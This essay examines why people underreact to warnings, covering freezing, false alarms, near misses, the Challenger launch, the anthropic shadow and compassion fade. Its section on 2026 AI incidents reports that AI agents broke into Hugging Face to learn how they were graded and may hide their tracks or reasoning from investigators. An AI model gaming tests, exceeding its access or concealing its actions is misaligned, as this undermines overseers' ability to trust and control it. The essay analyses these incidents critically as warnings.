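Leach's research on freezing is a poor basis for estimating what percentage of people freeze. In *Why people freeze in an emergency* (2004), he analysed witness testimony, survivor debriefings and official inquiries into shipwrecks and aircraft emergencies. These records can show that people freeze, but not how many, because inquiries concentrate on disasters with many deaths and a witness is more likely to remember one man sitting still in a burning cabin than the twenty who got up.

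Freezing also differs from doubting a warning. In *Survival psychology*, Leach (2011) describes passengers in the 1985 fire at Manchester airport who stayed in their seats until the smoke reached them. He attributes freezing to impaired thinking, and an experiment he ran with a colleague gives this some support. Parachutists tested shortly before a jump had worse working memory than on a day when they were not jumping. Someone whose mind has gone blank has not judged the fire harmless, so even if the 70 or 80 percent figure were accurate, it would be weak evidence about people who hear a warning, understand it and go back to work.

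Disaster researchers have long found that mass panic is rare, as popular accounts say, and some of what looks like panic is sensible. Mawson points out that rushing for the exits may be the only rational thing to do in a burning building. Officials who expect panic have a reason to soften or withhold a warning, and a softened warning is easier to disbelieve.

### When checking is sensible

Suppose 1 percent of storms flood a certain town. The alarm sounds in 90 percent of those storms and in 5 percent of the others. Out of 10,000 storms, 100 bring a flood, and the alarm sounds for 90 of them. It also sounds for 495 of the 9,900 harmless storms. So when the alarm sounds, the chance of a flood is 90 in 585, or about 15 percent, and a resident who thinks "it's probably nothing" is right.

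Suppose the resident then takes a short walk to check a second sign, such as the level of the river, that is equally reliable and independent of the first. Both signs appear in 81 of the storms that bring a flood and in about 25 of the harmless ones, so seeing both raises the chance of a flood to 77 percent. If the river looks normal, the chance falls to 2 percent.

But leaving can be the right choice even when the warning is probably false. Suppose that staying through a real flood carries a one in a thousand chance of death. The US government values a statistical life at $14.2 million, which makes leaving worth about $2,200 to each person after the alarm alone, $11,000 if the second sign confirms it and $270 if it does not. If a night away costs someone $500, they should check when there is time and leave without checking when there isn't. In a tower, where staying through a real fire might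 kill one person in ten, leaving is worth it even if the chance of a fire is only 2 percent, so checking first wastes time.

The second sign also has to be independent of the first. Denver residents switched between television stations to settle conflicting reports, but two stations repeating the same sheriff's warning count as one source. Neighbours' calm is also weak evidence if they are waiting to see what everyone else does.

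On September 11, 2001, people in the South Tower of the World Trade Center had unusually good reasons to check whether they needed to leave. For sixteen minutes, only the North Tower had been hit. At about 9:00, they heard an announcement telling them to return to their offices. Less than a minute before the second plane hit, they heard another saying they could leave if conditions on their floor warranted it. One survivor remembered reading that a plane had hit the other tower, then standing with colleagues "kind of paralyzed, undecided", looking for guidance.

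The second plane struck at 9:03, and the lowest floor it hit was the 78th. By then, about three quarters of the people who had been above that floor had already gone below the impact zone. Afterwards, at least 18 people escaped down the only staircase still passable. About 630 people died in the tower, and only 11 of them had been below the 78th floor. Most of those who delayed longest on the upper floors died, so the survivors' answers make delays there look shorter than they were.

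In the North Tower, the same few minutes of talking and packing made little difference to who survived. Nobody above the 91st floor could get out, however fast they reacted. The people below had 102 minutes before the building collapsed, and nearly 99 percent of them survived. But at 8:50, nobody in either tower could know how much time they had.

### False alarms and better warnings

False alarms ought to make people slower to respond. If the flood alarm sounded in 20 percent of harmless storms instead of 5 percent, the chance of a flood when it sounded would be only 4 percent. Robinson and Higgins say that people who have experienced false alarms may rationally decide that they need not act. Their example is a 1990 chemical fire in Ephrata, Pennsylvania, when 82 percent of those involved did not evacuate. Workers thought from previous experience that the fire would not affect them, though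 some later reported that it had burned holes in their jackets. There was no comparison group that had experienced fewer false alarms, so we can't tell how much the earlier ones affected people's response to the fire.

Studies disagree about whether false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. But the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that earlier false alarms had little influence on who evacuated. This could be because people have days to follow a hurricane forecast themselves, but may have only a siren to warn them of a tornado.

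A good warning leaves people with less to check. According to the National Academies, people are more likely to act in time if a message covers what to do, when to do it, which places are in danger, what the hazard is and what it could do, and who is sending the message. The Denver police covered nearly all of this in a few sentences, but they got the time wrong. The National Academies also want warnings to be clear, specific, accurate, consistent and certain. Certainty and accuracy can conflict when forecasters are unsure. One solution is to admit that details of the hazard are changing while making clear that experts agree on what people should do.

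Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2018), in *Milling and Public Warnings*, tested whether a fuller message would reduce milling. They showed people mobile phone alerts containing different amounts of information, and examined whether people understood and believed the alert, took it personally, could decide what to do, and intended to look for confirmation first. People who saw the longer alerts were less inclined to search for more information. However, the study measured only intentions, and people who aren't in danger may overestimate how readily they would act. The longer alerts probably had this effect because they gave people more of the information they would otherwise have searched for, rather than because of their length.

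At the World Trade Center, people who received more information took longer to leave. The kind of information may explain this, because news of a plane crash gives people something to discuss but doesn't tell them what to do, as an instruction from a trusted source would. Of the North Tower survivors who were given information before they left, 57 percent learned what had happened, but only 28 percent were told to leave, and 17 percent were told to stay.

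Warnings about nuclear war and AI often come from eminent sources and describe the danger vividly, but they seldom tell people what to do or by when. People also can't check the danger for themselves, as they can by going to look at a rising river. It is far from certain that findings from floods and fires apply to dangers that develop over years, but if they do, we should expect people to read and talk about these warnings a great deal and do little else.

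### Hindsight

Yamori (2009), in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias*, argues that the bias mostly takes shape after an alert, as people try to make sense of what happened, and is not strong while they are facing it. A man who hears heavy rain at midnight and goes back to sleep is doing what he has done on many other wet nights. This looks like a mistake only if the hillside collapses, and researchers do not usually interview people when no collapse occurs.

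Sawada, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship Between Disaster Prevention Weather Information and Residents’ Awareness*, studied the landslides and floods that killed 77 people in Hiroshima in August 2014. They interviewed five residents ten years later and analysed 88 published accounts. Of the 88 people in these accounts, 49 moved to safety or prepared to, 32 of them because they had seen a landslide or flooding. The researchers conclude that normalcy bias kept residents from acting on weather information.

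Much of this evidence has a simpler explanation. Only one or two of the 88 people mentioned any particular kind of official weather warning, and people who had not seen a warning could not have underestimated it. The landslide alert went out at 1:15 in the morning, when many would have been asleep. Leaving was also dangerous by the time the damage began. One woman set out just before 3:00 and turned back because of collapsed walls and the state of the road. Going upstairs, as several families did, may have been their best option.

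Two of the interviews fit normalcy bias better. One man found the evening rain unlike any he had known, but went to bed after his mother told him that the mountain had not collapsed in her 86 years. Another saw a vehicle swept away and found the lid of the storage space under his kitchen floor floating, yet stayed because he believed his house was safe. But both men described their state of mind ten years after the event, so hindsight may have affected their accounts.

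Evidence recorded at the time can't be distorted by hindsight. At 8:48 on 11 September, two minutes after the first plane hit, a man on the 78th floor of the North Tower phoned the Port Authority police to ask whether his office needed to evacuate. The officer told him to go right away. The man asked "Right now?", and then mentioned that the hallways were full of smoke. He hesitated, but he was asking for instructions, and nothing in the call suggests that he thought the danger was small.

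Yamori's critics could also point to behavior that is hard to explain as a later invention, such as the festive crowds Thompson describes, who watched and cheered as the Rio Grande rose. But to test the bias properly, researchers would have to ask people during an alert how likely they thought the danger was to reach them, and compare the answers with what forecasters knew at the time. They would also have to include alerts that no disaster followed, when the people who stayed calm were right. Without such comparisons, the evidence that people consistently underestimate the danger is much weaker than the evidence that they check warnings.

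## How uneventful experience produces complacency

Like false alarms, quiet years give people a reason to stay calm. Suppose a town has a 1 percent chance of a disastrous flood each year. The chance of going thirty years without one is 0.99 to the 30th power, or about 74 percent. So in about three out of four such towns, someone who has lived there for thirty years has never seen a disastrous flood there, and has no reason from personal experience to prepare for one.

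Those thirty years are weak evidence of safety. If the yearly risk were 0.1 percent instead, the chance of thirty quiet years would be 97 percent, which is only 1.3 times as high. A resident who began by thinking the two levels of risk equally likely should now be 57 percent confident in the lower one. Experience is a much better guide to common dangers, since a town with a 10 percent yearly risk would have only a 4 percent chance of staying dry for thirty years.

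### Learning the odds from experience

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who had to discover them. In the study, 100 students in Haifa chose between pairs of gambles for small amounts of real money. Half the students read a description of each gamble. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before choosing one for a single draw that counted. Each student faced three of the six problems, so each group had 25 people per problem.

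In the problem most like buying insurance, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average. Only 36 percent of the students who read the odds took it, compared with 72 percent of those who had learned about the outcomes by pressing buttons. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

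The students who pressed buttons typically stopped after about seven presses of each, and an event with a 10 percent chance fails to appear in seven tries 48 percent of the time. In the insurance-like problem, 12 of the 25 students saw the large loss less often than its true rate. All 12 gambled, compared with six of the other 13. Recent outcomes also seemed to count for more. Outcomes from the second half of students' presses predicted 75 percent of their choices, compared with 59 percent for the first half.

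Fox and Hadar (2006), in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that nearly all of this was sampling error, meaning that the students happened to see unrepresentative outcomes. They reanalysed the original data and found that most choices made sense given the odds each student had seen. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students, whose estimates of the odds closely matched what they had seen, with a typical correlation of 0.97.

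A much larger analysis mostly supports them. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Sampling error was the largest cause of the gap. People who could decide when to stop sampling missed at least one possible outcome in 36 percent of trials. But some of the gap remained even when people's experience closely matched the true odds. The overall gap was also smaller than in the 2004 study, averaging 10 to 13 percentage points, or about 20 when one option was certain. The evidence that people give extra weight to recent outcomes was mixed.

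People can become complacent without any error in memory or reasoning, because they have too little experience of the threat. This doesn't fully explain complacency about nuclear war or AI, because many people have heard experts' estimates of those risks. In later experiments, people chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. At first they tended to accept the certain loss, but they came to prefer the gamble after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds. There is a 77 percent chance that five rounds pass without the large loss. If the same thing happens outside the laboratory, even people who believe a published estimate may stop acting on it after a few quiet years.

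### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have been a disaster but was not. People should learn more from a near miss than from a quiet year, because it shows them how a disaster could happen.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested whether people learn from near misses. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of an uncrewed space mission who, short of time, had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw and a review by other engineers. Each participant read one of three endings. In the first, the spacecraft worked. In the second, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because of where the sun happened to be. In the third, the spacecraft was lost. The manager's decisions were the same each time, yet participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss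 as after the success, and much lower after the loss. The NASA employees and contractors made the same mistake as the students.

In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to decide each day whether to risk damaging the wheels of a Mars rover. Everyone read the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses, and that group took more risks. Its members felt less at risk, though they did not necessarily think failure was less likely.

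The same happens with hurricanes. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) describes experiments in which people who read that they had escaped damage in earlier storms were less willing to buy flood insurance or evacuate, apparently because they mistook good luck for resilience.

Outside an experiment, it can be reasonable to feel safer after escaping damage. Suppose half the houses on a coast are sturdy, with a 10 percent chance of damage in a hurricane, and half are fragile, with a 50 percent chance. An owner who doesn't know which kind they have faces a 30 percent risk. After three hurricanes without damage, the house is probably sturdy, and the risk in the next hurricane is about 16 percent. The experiments avoid much of this problem by telling participants the odds, though some may have suspected that the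 odds didn't apply to their own house.

Emphasising what nearly went wrong can reverse the effect. *Close encounters* (Dillon) calls a near miss "resilient" if it makes people think that their defences worked and "vulnerable" if it makes them think of the harm they narrowly avoided. A storm that leaves a house untouched but drops a tree on the neighbour's empty car could be either. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened than as one that did not happen. The pattern held for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling.

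Most of these experiments come from the same few researchers and use imagined situations. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) reports four further studies and attributes risky choices after near misses to people neglecting the underlying odds.

Whether people find a near miss reassuring depends on how they interpret it. An article from AIHA, an association of workplace health professionals, therefore goes too far when it calls the research "unequivocal" that people usually find near misses reassuring, and describes safety professionals as nearly alone in routinely seeing them as warnings. Managers can influence how staff interpret these events. Design World reports on a study of two decades of problems aboard uncrewed NASA missions, in which staff recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency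 and stressed the project's significance.

### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas had escaped through it. NASA managers had known about problems with the seals since 1977, according to Vice, and engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier launches.

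In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why NASA kept flying the shuttle. She attributed this to the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people in an organisation come to accept something they first recognised as a departure from the standard. She found that NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, went through the same steps repeatedly.

1. Engineers saw a sign of danger. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring, which the design did not allow for.
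2. They officially acknowledged that the risk might be higher than they had thought.
3. They reviewed the evidence, and calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal the joint.
4. They officially accepted the damage as a tolerable risk.
5. The shuttle flew and came back, which seemed to confirm their judgement.

When engineers found worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted rather than with the original design. In April 1985, one ring failed completely and gas reached the backup. NASA imposed a formal restriction on launches, then waived it for each later flight. Vaughan argued that the people involved were mostly following the rules, and that each decision looked reasonable to them at the time.

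Normalisation does not explain everything that happened. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. Some of the people who knew the seals best had therefore stopped regarding the damage as normal. Vaughan argues that they couldn't prove their case to the standard NASA expected, partly because they had helped justify the earlier flights.

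When the engineers looked for a link with temperature, they also left out the evidence that would have helped them most, the flights with undamaged seals. The flights with damaged seals showed no clear pattern on their own. The presidential commission on the accident later looked at both groups and found that all four launches below 65 degrees Fahrenheit had damaged seals, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones.

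The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The shuttle program had flown 24 successful missions before Challenger's last launch. The chance of 24 successes was 79 percent by the engineers' estimate and almost 100 percent by the managers'. That record therefore gave very little reason to prefer the managers' estimate, even though the two estimates differed by a factor of a thousand.

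### Record disasters and successful prevention

Even a disaster can make people less careful about smaller dangers. Keio University's *Measuring the tremors of an earthquake-savvy public* (2016) describes a survey that the geophysicist Satoko Oki conducted in Japan about a year before the tsunami of March 2011. She asked more than 2,000 people how high a tsunami had to be to pose a serious threat. About a month after the disaster, in which waves reached 40 metres, she and the psychologist Kazuya Nakayachi surveyed 1,036 people and compared their answers with those of 733 earlier respondents from the same prefectures.

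Oki had expected people to fear smaller waves than before, but Nakayachi correctly expected the opposite. Many people now saw a three-metre wave as no great threat, although it can destroy a house. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, the habit of judging a number against one already in mind. The surveys questioned different people, so they don't show individuals changing their minds, but it is hard to see why two groups from the same places would otherwise differ in this direction. People who picture AI causing human extinction may similarly find a break-in at one company too small to matter.

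Successful prevention can also make a threat look exaggerated, which is known as the *preparedness paradox*. In the late 1990s, organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers that might fail in the year 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Little went wrong on 1 January, and many people decided the danger had been overblown.

They had some evidence for this. Italy and Russia did far less to prepare and also had few problems, although they may have benefited from software that companies had repaired elsewhere. The ozone layer is a clearer case of successful prevention. Scientists could measure the ozone and the chemicals destroying it, so they had evidence that the international ban on those chemicals worked. Without measurements like these, or a comparison with places that did nothing, people can't easily tell a prevented disaster from a false alarm.

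Protection can increase the harm from a later disaster. If a levee fails only in a flood so large that it has a 0.5 percent chance of happening each year, the people behind it have an 86 percent chance of thirty years without flooding. They may take those years as proof that the land is safe and build more houses on it.

### Disasters that leave no survivors

The town's quiet years are some evidence, though weak, because residents would have noticed a flood. But nobody can look back on their own species' extinction, so everyone who examines the record will find that humanity survived, however dangerous the past was. Some researchers call the resulting gap in the evidence the *anthropic shadow*, and argue that a history of survival makes the risk of extinction look lower than it is.

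The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this idea in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. An older thought experiment from the philosopher John Leslie gives one reason to doubt it. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but can still reasonably conclude that they meant to miss. Similarly, people may be entitled to treat their own existence as evidence that the danger was small.

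The disagreement makes only a modest practical difference because the record is so short. About 81 years have passed since the first nuclear weapons. The chance of surviving that long is 44 percent if the yearly risk of extinction is 1 percent, and 92 percent if it is 0.1 percent. Counting survival fully as evidence, rather than ignoring it, therefore only doubles the odds in favour of the lower risk. For highly capable AI, the record covers only a few years.

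This problem applies only to disasters that leave nobody to study them. People would have survived a small nuclear war, so the absence of one since 1945 is real evidence. People can also study near misses, so it is important to interpret those correctly.

### The AI incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how they were being graded in a test. Other incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic became public over the following weeks. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes two main interpretations of the incidents.

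Many AI safety researchers see the incidents as warnings about *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. They expect alignment to become harder as agents learn to conceal their reasoning, and they expect the incidents to become more common and damaging. Many cybersecurity professionals attribute the incidents to companies neglecting basic precautions, and do not think the break-ins marked a new level of hacking ability.

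Unlike the participants who praised the lucky manager, both groups agree that something went wrong, but they disagree about whether these failures could lead to a much larger disaster. Challenger's damaged seals were a clear near miss because more of the same damage could destroy the shuttle. Treating the Hugging Face break-in as a near miss for a catastrophe also requires believing that more capable agents will behave in similar ways and that people will fail to stop them.

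Kapoor and Narayanan, who take a middle position, think that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in but that controlling more capable agents will require further research. They also admit that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing. This is a considerable concession to critics of their 2025 essay, in which they argued that the risks come mainly from how people deploy AI.

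They find the incidents somewhat reassuring because the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. But investigators can say this only about the agents they caught, and they would have missed any that hid their actions successfully.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). In its lawsuit, filed in November, California describes the attack as a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. Both could be correct, since a foreseeable failure can also be a warning.

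Vaughan's account suggests watching whether companies respond to each incident by changing their systems until the behaviour stops, or by deciding after a review that a certain amount of it is acceptable. A fall in reported incidents could mean that better security was all that was needed, or that agents had become better at hiding. To tell which, investigators would need detection methods that agents could not evade, such as records that the agents cannot see or alter.

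## Why larger death tolls do not bring proportionate feeling

Some people accept that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, yet are less moved by it than by one child missing in the next town. Writers often call this "numbing", but they use the word for two different ideas.

### Lifton's numbing and Slovic's

In 1962, Lifton interviewed survivors of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. Many told him that they had soon stopped feeling anything among the dead and dying, although they still saw and understood what was happening. He called this psychic numbing and thought it protected them from unbearable horror. He later extended the term to people who lived under the threat of nuclear war but had never seen a bomb explode.

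The later use is much harder to test. The survivors had every reason to feel horror, and they remembered the feeling stopping. But an interviewer who met a calm man in Ohio in 1983 who seldom thought about nuclear war couldn't easily tell whether he was suppressing his dread or had none because, like Fiske's typical American, he thought war unlikely.

Psychophysical numbing is a claim about numbers, and it doesn't require any hidden horror. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues based it on the study of the senses. Lighting a candle makes an obvious difference in a dark room and almost none in a sunlit one. In the same way, they argue, each further life at risk adds less to concern as the total grows. A simple formula for this is

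concern = *N*^*a*,

where *N* is the number of lives and *a* is between 0 and 1. If *a* is 0.5, concern is the square root of the number of lives. The first life adds 1 and the 10,001st adds 0.005, and 10,000 deaths cause only 100 times as much concern as one.

Slovic also makes a stronger claim, that concern can fall as the number of victims rises. Researchers call this *compassion fade* or *compassion collapse*. In *Pseudoinefficacy*, Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015) explain that with numbing, people value two lives less than twice as much as one, but with compassion collapse they may value two lives less than one. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) concluded in *Compassion Fade* that the decline may begin with the second person in danger. The formula can't produce such a fall, because *N*^*a* always rises with *N* when *a* is above 0, so evidence for numbing is not enough to show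 collapse.

It isn't obviously a mistake for feeling not to grow in proportion to the death toll. Nobody could grieve eight billion times as hard for humanity as for one person, and a limit on feeling does no harm if people base their decisions on the number of deaths. It does harm when they judge how much a disaster matters by how strongly they feel about it. Slovic, Zionts and colleagues, writing about the genocide in Darfur, argue that people do this. They say the statistics of mass killing fail to stir emotion and so fail to move people to act, and conclude that we cannot depend on intuitive feeling alone.

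### Saving the same number from a larger group

The formula also predicts that saving the same number of people will seem less valuable when more people are at risk. If *a* is 0.5, saving 4,500 people out of 11,000 reduces concern from 104.9 to 80.6, a fall of 24.3. Saving 4,500 out of 250,000 reduces it by only 4.5, so the first rescue should seem about five times as valuable.

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) found across two studies that people rated saving a fixed number of lives as more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk overall. People thought it better, for example, to save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 than 4,500 out of 250,000. In a third study, people said a medical treatment would have to save far more lives to deserve the same funding when the disease threatened more people.

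Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two studies with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. Both attempts at Study 2 reproduced the original result. After setting aside other measured factors, the size of the group at risk explained 62 percent of the variation in answers in one attempt and 24 percent in the other, compared with 55 percent in the original. But in all three attempts at Study 1, people preferred to save the smaller proportion, the opposite of the original result.

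The original Study 1 effect explained 14 percent of the variation, and the reversed effects explained 6, 21 and 13 percent, so these reversals are not a weak effect disappearing in a larger sample. Something about the procedure or the participants seems to determine which way people lean. Ziano and his co-authors consider several possibilities, including how people compare the options, what they already know, their politics and a preference for helping their own country.

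Someone can also have good reasons for either preference while fully grasping how many people 4,500 is. One person might think that a camp of 250,000 people should get help first because it is in worse trouble. Another might think that saving 41 percent of a small town would keep its school and clinic open, while saving 2 percent of a city would leave it in ruins.

### One victim or many

The same preference for large proportions could explain why people seem to do more for one identified person than for a statistic. A girl trapped in a well is the entire group at risk, so rescuing her saves 100 percent of it. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, considered this as one of four possible causes. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, doubted that it was the full explanation, because a particular person also seems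 to stir emotion that a general category does not.

In the best-known test, *The identified victim effect* (2005), Kogut and Ritov asked Israeli students to help pay for a drug that would save either one sick child or a group of eight. Some students saw the children's names, ages and photographs. Identifying the single child made students more willing to contribute, but identifying the eight made essentially no difference. Students reported the most distress when they read about one identified child. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) similarly reported that people gave more to an identified victim than to statistical ones.

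These results have held up badly. In 2016, Lee and Feeley pooled 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, enough to explain a quarter of one percent of the variation in help. In the largest study they included, with 12,802 participants, the correlation was 0.004. Maier and his colleagues later reanalysed the same experiments, found signs that journals had favoured positive results, and put the corrected correlation at 0.002. They also tried to replicate the 2007 experiment, and FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists that attempt as a failure, with an effect of 0.000.

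Other researchers repeated the Kogut and Ritov experiment in 2019 with 1,835 Americans. Neither the number of children nor the identifying details affected how much people would give, how upset they felt or how much sympathy they had. Participants divided an imaginary $5 and many gave all of it, so the limit may have hidden a difference. But the measure was sensitive enough to show that people would give less to children with Russian names. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) also found no difference between charity appeals about one victim and appeals about many.

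These failures count against compassion collapse, but they fit numbing quite well. Someone who offers $3 to save one child and $3 to save eight values each child in the group at an eighth as much as the single child. If concern were proportional to lives, and people had enough money to express it, they would give much more to the group.

*Helping one or helping many?* (Butts, Lunt and colleagues, 2019) is more favourable to compassion collapse. It pooled 41 studies with 13,259 participants and found that people were less willing to help larger groups and gave them less help. Group size had no significant effect on empathy, but people expected helping a larger group to feel less good and achieve less. If that is right, a person who gives nothing to a famine appeal may feel plenty of sympathy but think that $20 would make no difference. These studies may have the same publication bias that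 Maier found in the research on identified victims, so I would put more weight on the large replications.

### Suppressed feeling

In 2011, the psychologists Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne proposed a rival explanation for compassion collapse. They argued that large numbers of victims can arouse strong feeling, but people suppress it because they expect it to cost them money or upset them. This explanation is closer to Lifton's idea than to Slovic's, and more hopeful, since people who are holding back compassion could choose to stop.

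Cameron and Payne tested whether compassion falls as the number of victims rises only when people expect a request for help. They had 120 people read about either one child or eight children in Darfur, and told some of the readers that they would later have to say how much they would donate. Those readers reported less compassion for eight children than for one, while readers who had heard nothing about donating reported more compassion for eight.

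Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues repeated this experiment with 1,177 people in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022). Participants felt somewhat more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not the researchers had mentioned a donation. Those who expected a request for money felt more compassion than the others.

Slovic was one of the researchers, so the people testing this rival theory were not neutral. The test was also weak. Fifty-nine percent of people who were told nothing about donating still expected a request, probably because the materials looked like a charity advertisement, and a third of those told to expect one did not. Hagman and colleagues also did not repeat Cameron and Payne's two other experiments. People may therefore still suppress compassion in some circumstances. But the replication also fits poorly with Slovic's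 stronger claim, because compassion rose with the number of children in both groups.

### What people pay and what they feel

Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, compared several measures in the same 25 people. Participants imagined being British ministers with up to £100,000 to spend on each of twelve projects to save people from floods. On average they gave £13,175 to save one person in Britain, £721 per person to save 32 people (about £23,000 in total), and £7.04 per person to save 10,812 (about £76,000 in total).

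Between one life and 32, this matches the formula with *a* at about 0.16, much stronger numbing than in the square-root example. The £100,000 limit can't explain much of it, because only two or three participants reached the limit on any of the smaller British projects. But the bigger mistake may be how little participants gave to save one life. At the US government's value of a statistical life, saving one person would justify the whole £100,000, so a minister using that value would fully fund all twelve projects.

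The participants then lay in a brain scanner and read 200 headlines about real people in danger. When the people in danger were British, activity fell in several brain regions as the number at risk rose, and no region became more active. When the people in danger were foreign, activity in many regions was highest when between 2 and 500 were at risk. But when participants stood to lose credits in a lottery, activity rose with the number of credits.

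This result looks like compassion collapse, but others from the same participants do not. After the scan, they rated headlines about more people as more upsetting. In three brain regions that earlier research had linked to feeling others' pain, the difference in response between learning that people had died and learning that they had survived grew with the number of people. A weaker response to a large number may only mean that the reader has no particular person to picture. With 25 participants, the scans are weak evidence either way.

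Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *Negative Perception of the COVID-19 Pandemic Is Dropping* reports that, in news and social media posts, words of fear and anger were more common in texts that mentioned fewer deaths. But this may reflect the type of text, since large death tolls often appear in histories and statistical reports, which use dry language whatever the subject.

The weaker claim, that concern grows more slowly than the number of lives, holds up fairly well in these tests, although no single value of *a* fits every task. The claim that concern falls as numbers rise is doubtful, and identifying a single victim seems to have almost no effect on average. Whether people prefer to save a larger share of a group depends on how researchers ask the question.

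### When the danger is to oneself

Nearly all of these studies measure sympathy for strangers or donations to them, not self-protection. A selfish person has no more reason to fear a disaster that kills a billion people than one that kills a thousand, if their own chance of dying is the same. So numbing to other people's deaths can't explain why Fiske's typical American, who expected to die in a nuclear war, did nothing to prevent one.

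Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012), in *The Risks We Dread*, came closer to studying self-protection. They told people that a disease, a factory accident or an earthquake would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their own town within a week, and asked them to rate how afraid they would be from 0 to 10. Among 83 Spanish students, fear was 1.4 points higher for 100 deaths than for 10, but no higher for 1,000 than for 100. The other experiments of this kind gave similar results.

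Even a selfish person has reason to fear 1,000 deaths more than 100. In a town of 100,000, that rise increases each resident's average chance of dying from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero suggest that fear levels off because about 100 deaths could include all of a typical person's family, friends and colleagues. When they asked people how many deaths would make them most afraid, the median answer was 100, and the median social circle was 77 people. But people with larger circles did not reliably give larger numbers, which is a problem for the theory.

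Each participant saw only one death toll, and may not have known whether 100 was a lot for a town like theirs. Some of the experiments also had only about ten people for each death toll, too few to rule out a modest difference. General confusion about numbers is a less likely explanation, since people in a similar experiment were clearly more upset at the thought of losing 1,000 euros than 100. No participants were asked whether they would leave town.

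### How bad extinction seems

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to say that the bigger difference was between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only extinction also ends humanity's whole future.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), using catastrophes that kill 80 or 100 percent of humanity. Most people ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. The researchers then asked them which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80 percent dead or from 80 to 100 percent. The table shows the share who chose the step to extinction in the original scenario and four variations.

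| Scenario | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and his co-authors conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the lost future. The results for zebras and sterility fit this, because those scenarios involve less immediate human death, although the sterility result was not statistically significant in the US sample. The effect of the reminder is harder to interpret, since participants may have guessed from it which answer the researchers wanted. Even so, half of the British sample and most of the Americans did not give that answer.

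The majority's answer to the original scenario is not evidence of numbing, because someone who counts every death equally will also say that the first step is four times as bad as the second, since it kills four times as many people. To reach Parfit's answer, a person has to think that the lost future matters more than the first step's additional deaths, which number about five billion. People who expect a long and happy future have more reason to think so, so it makes sense that describing such a future changed the most answers.

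Among 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86 percent of those who answered the original question chose the step to extinction. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgement may be a key reason why people take up such work. Involvement in the work could also have led people to the judgement, because the researchers recruited them through an effective altruism newsletter and groups devoted to existential risk, where many would have come across Parfit's argument.

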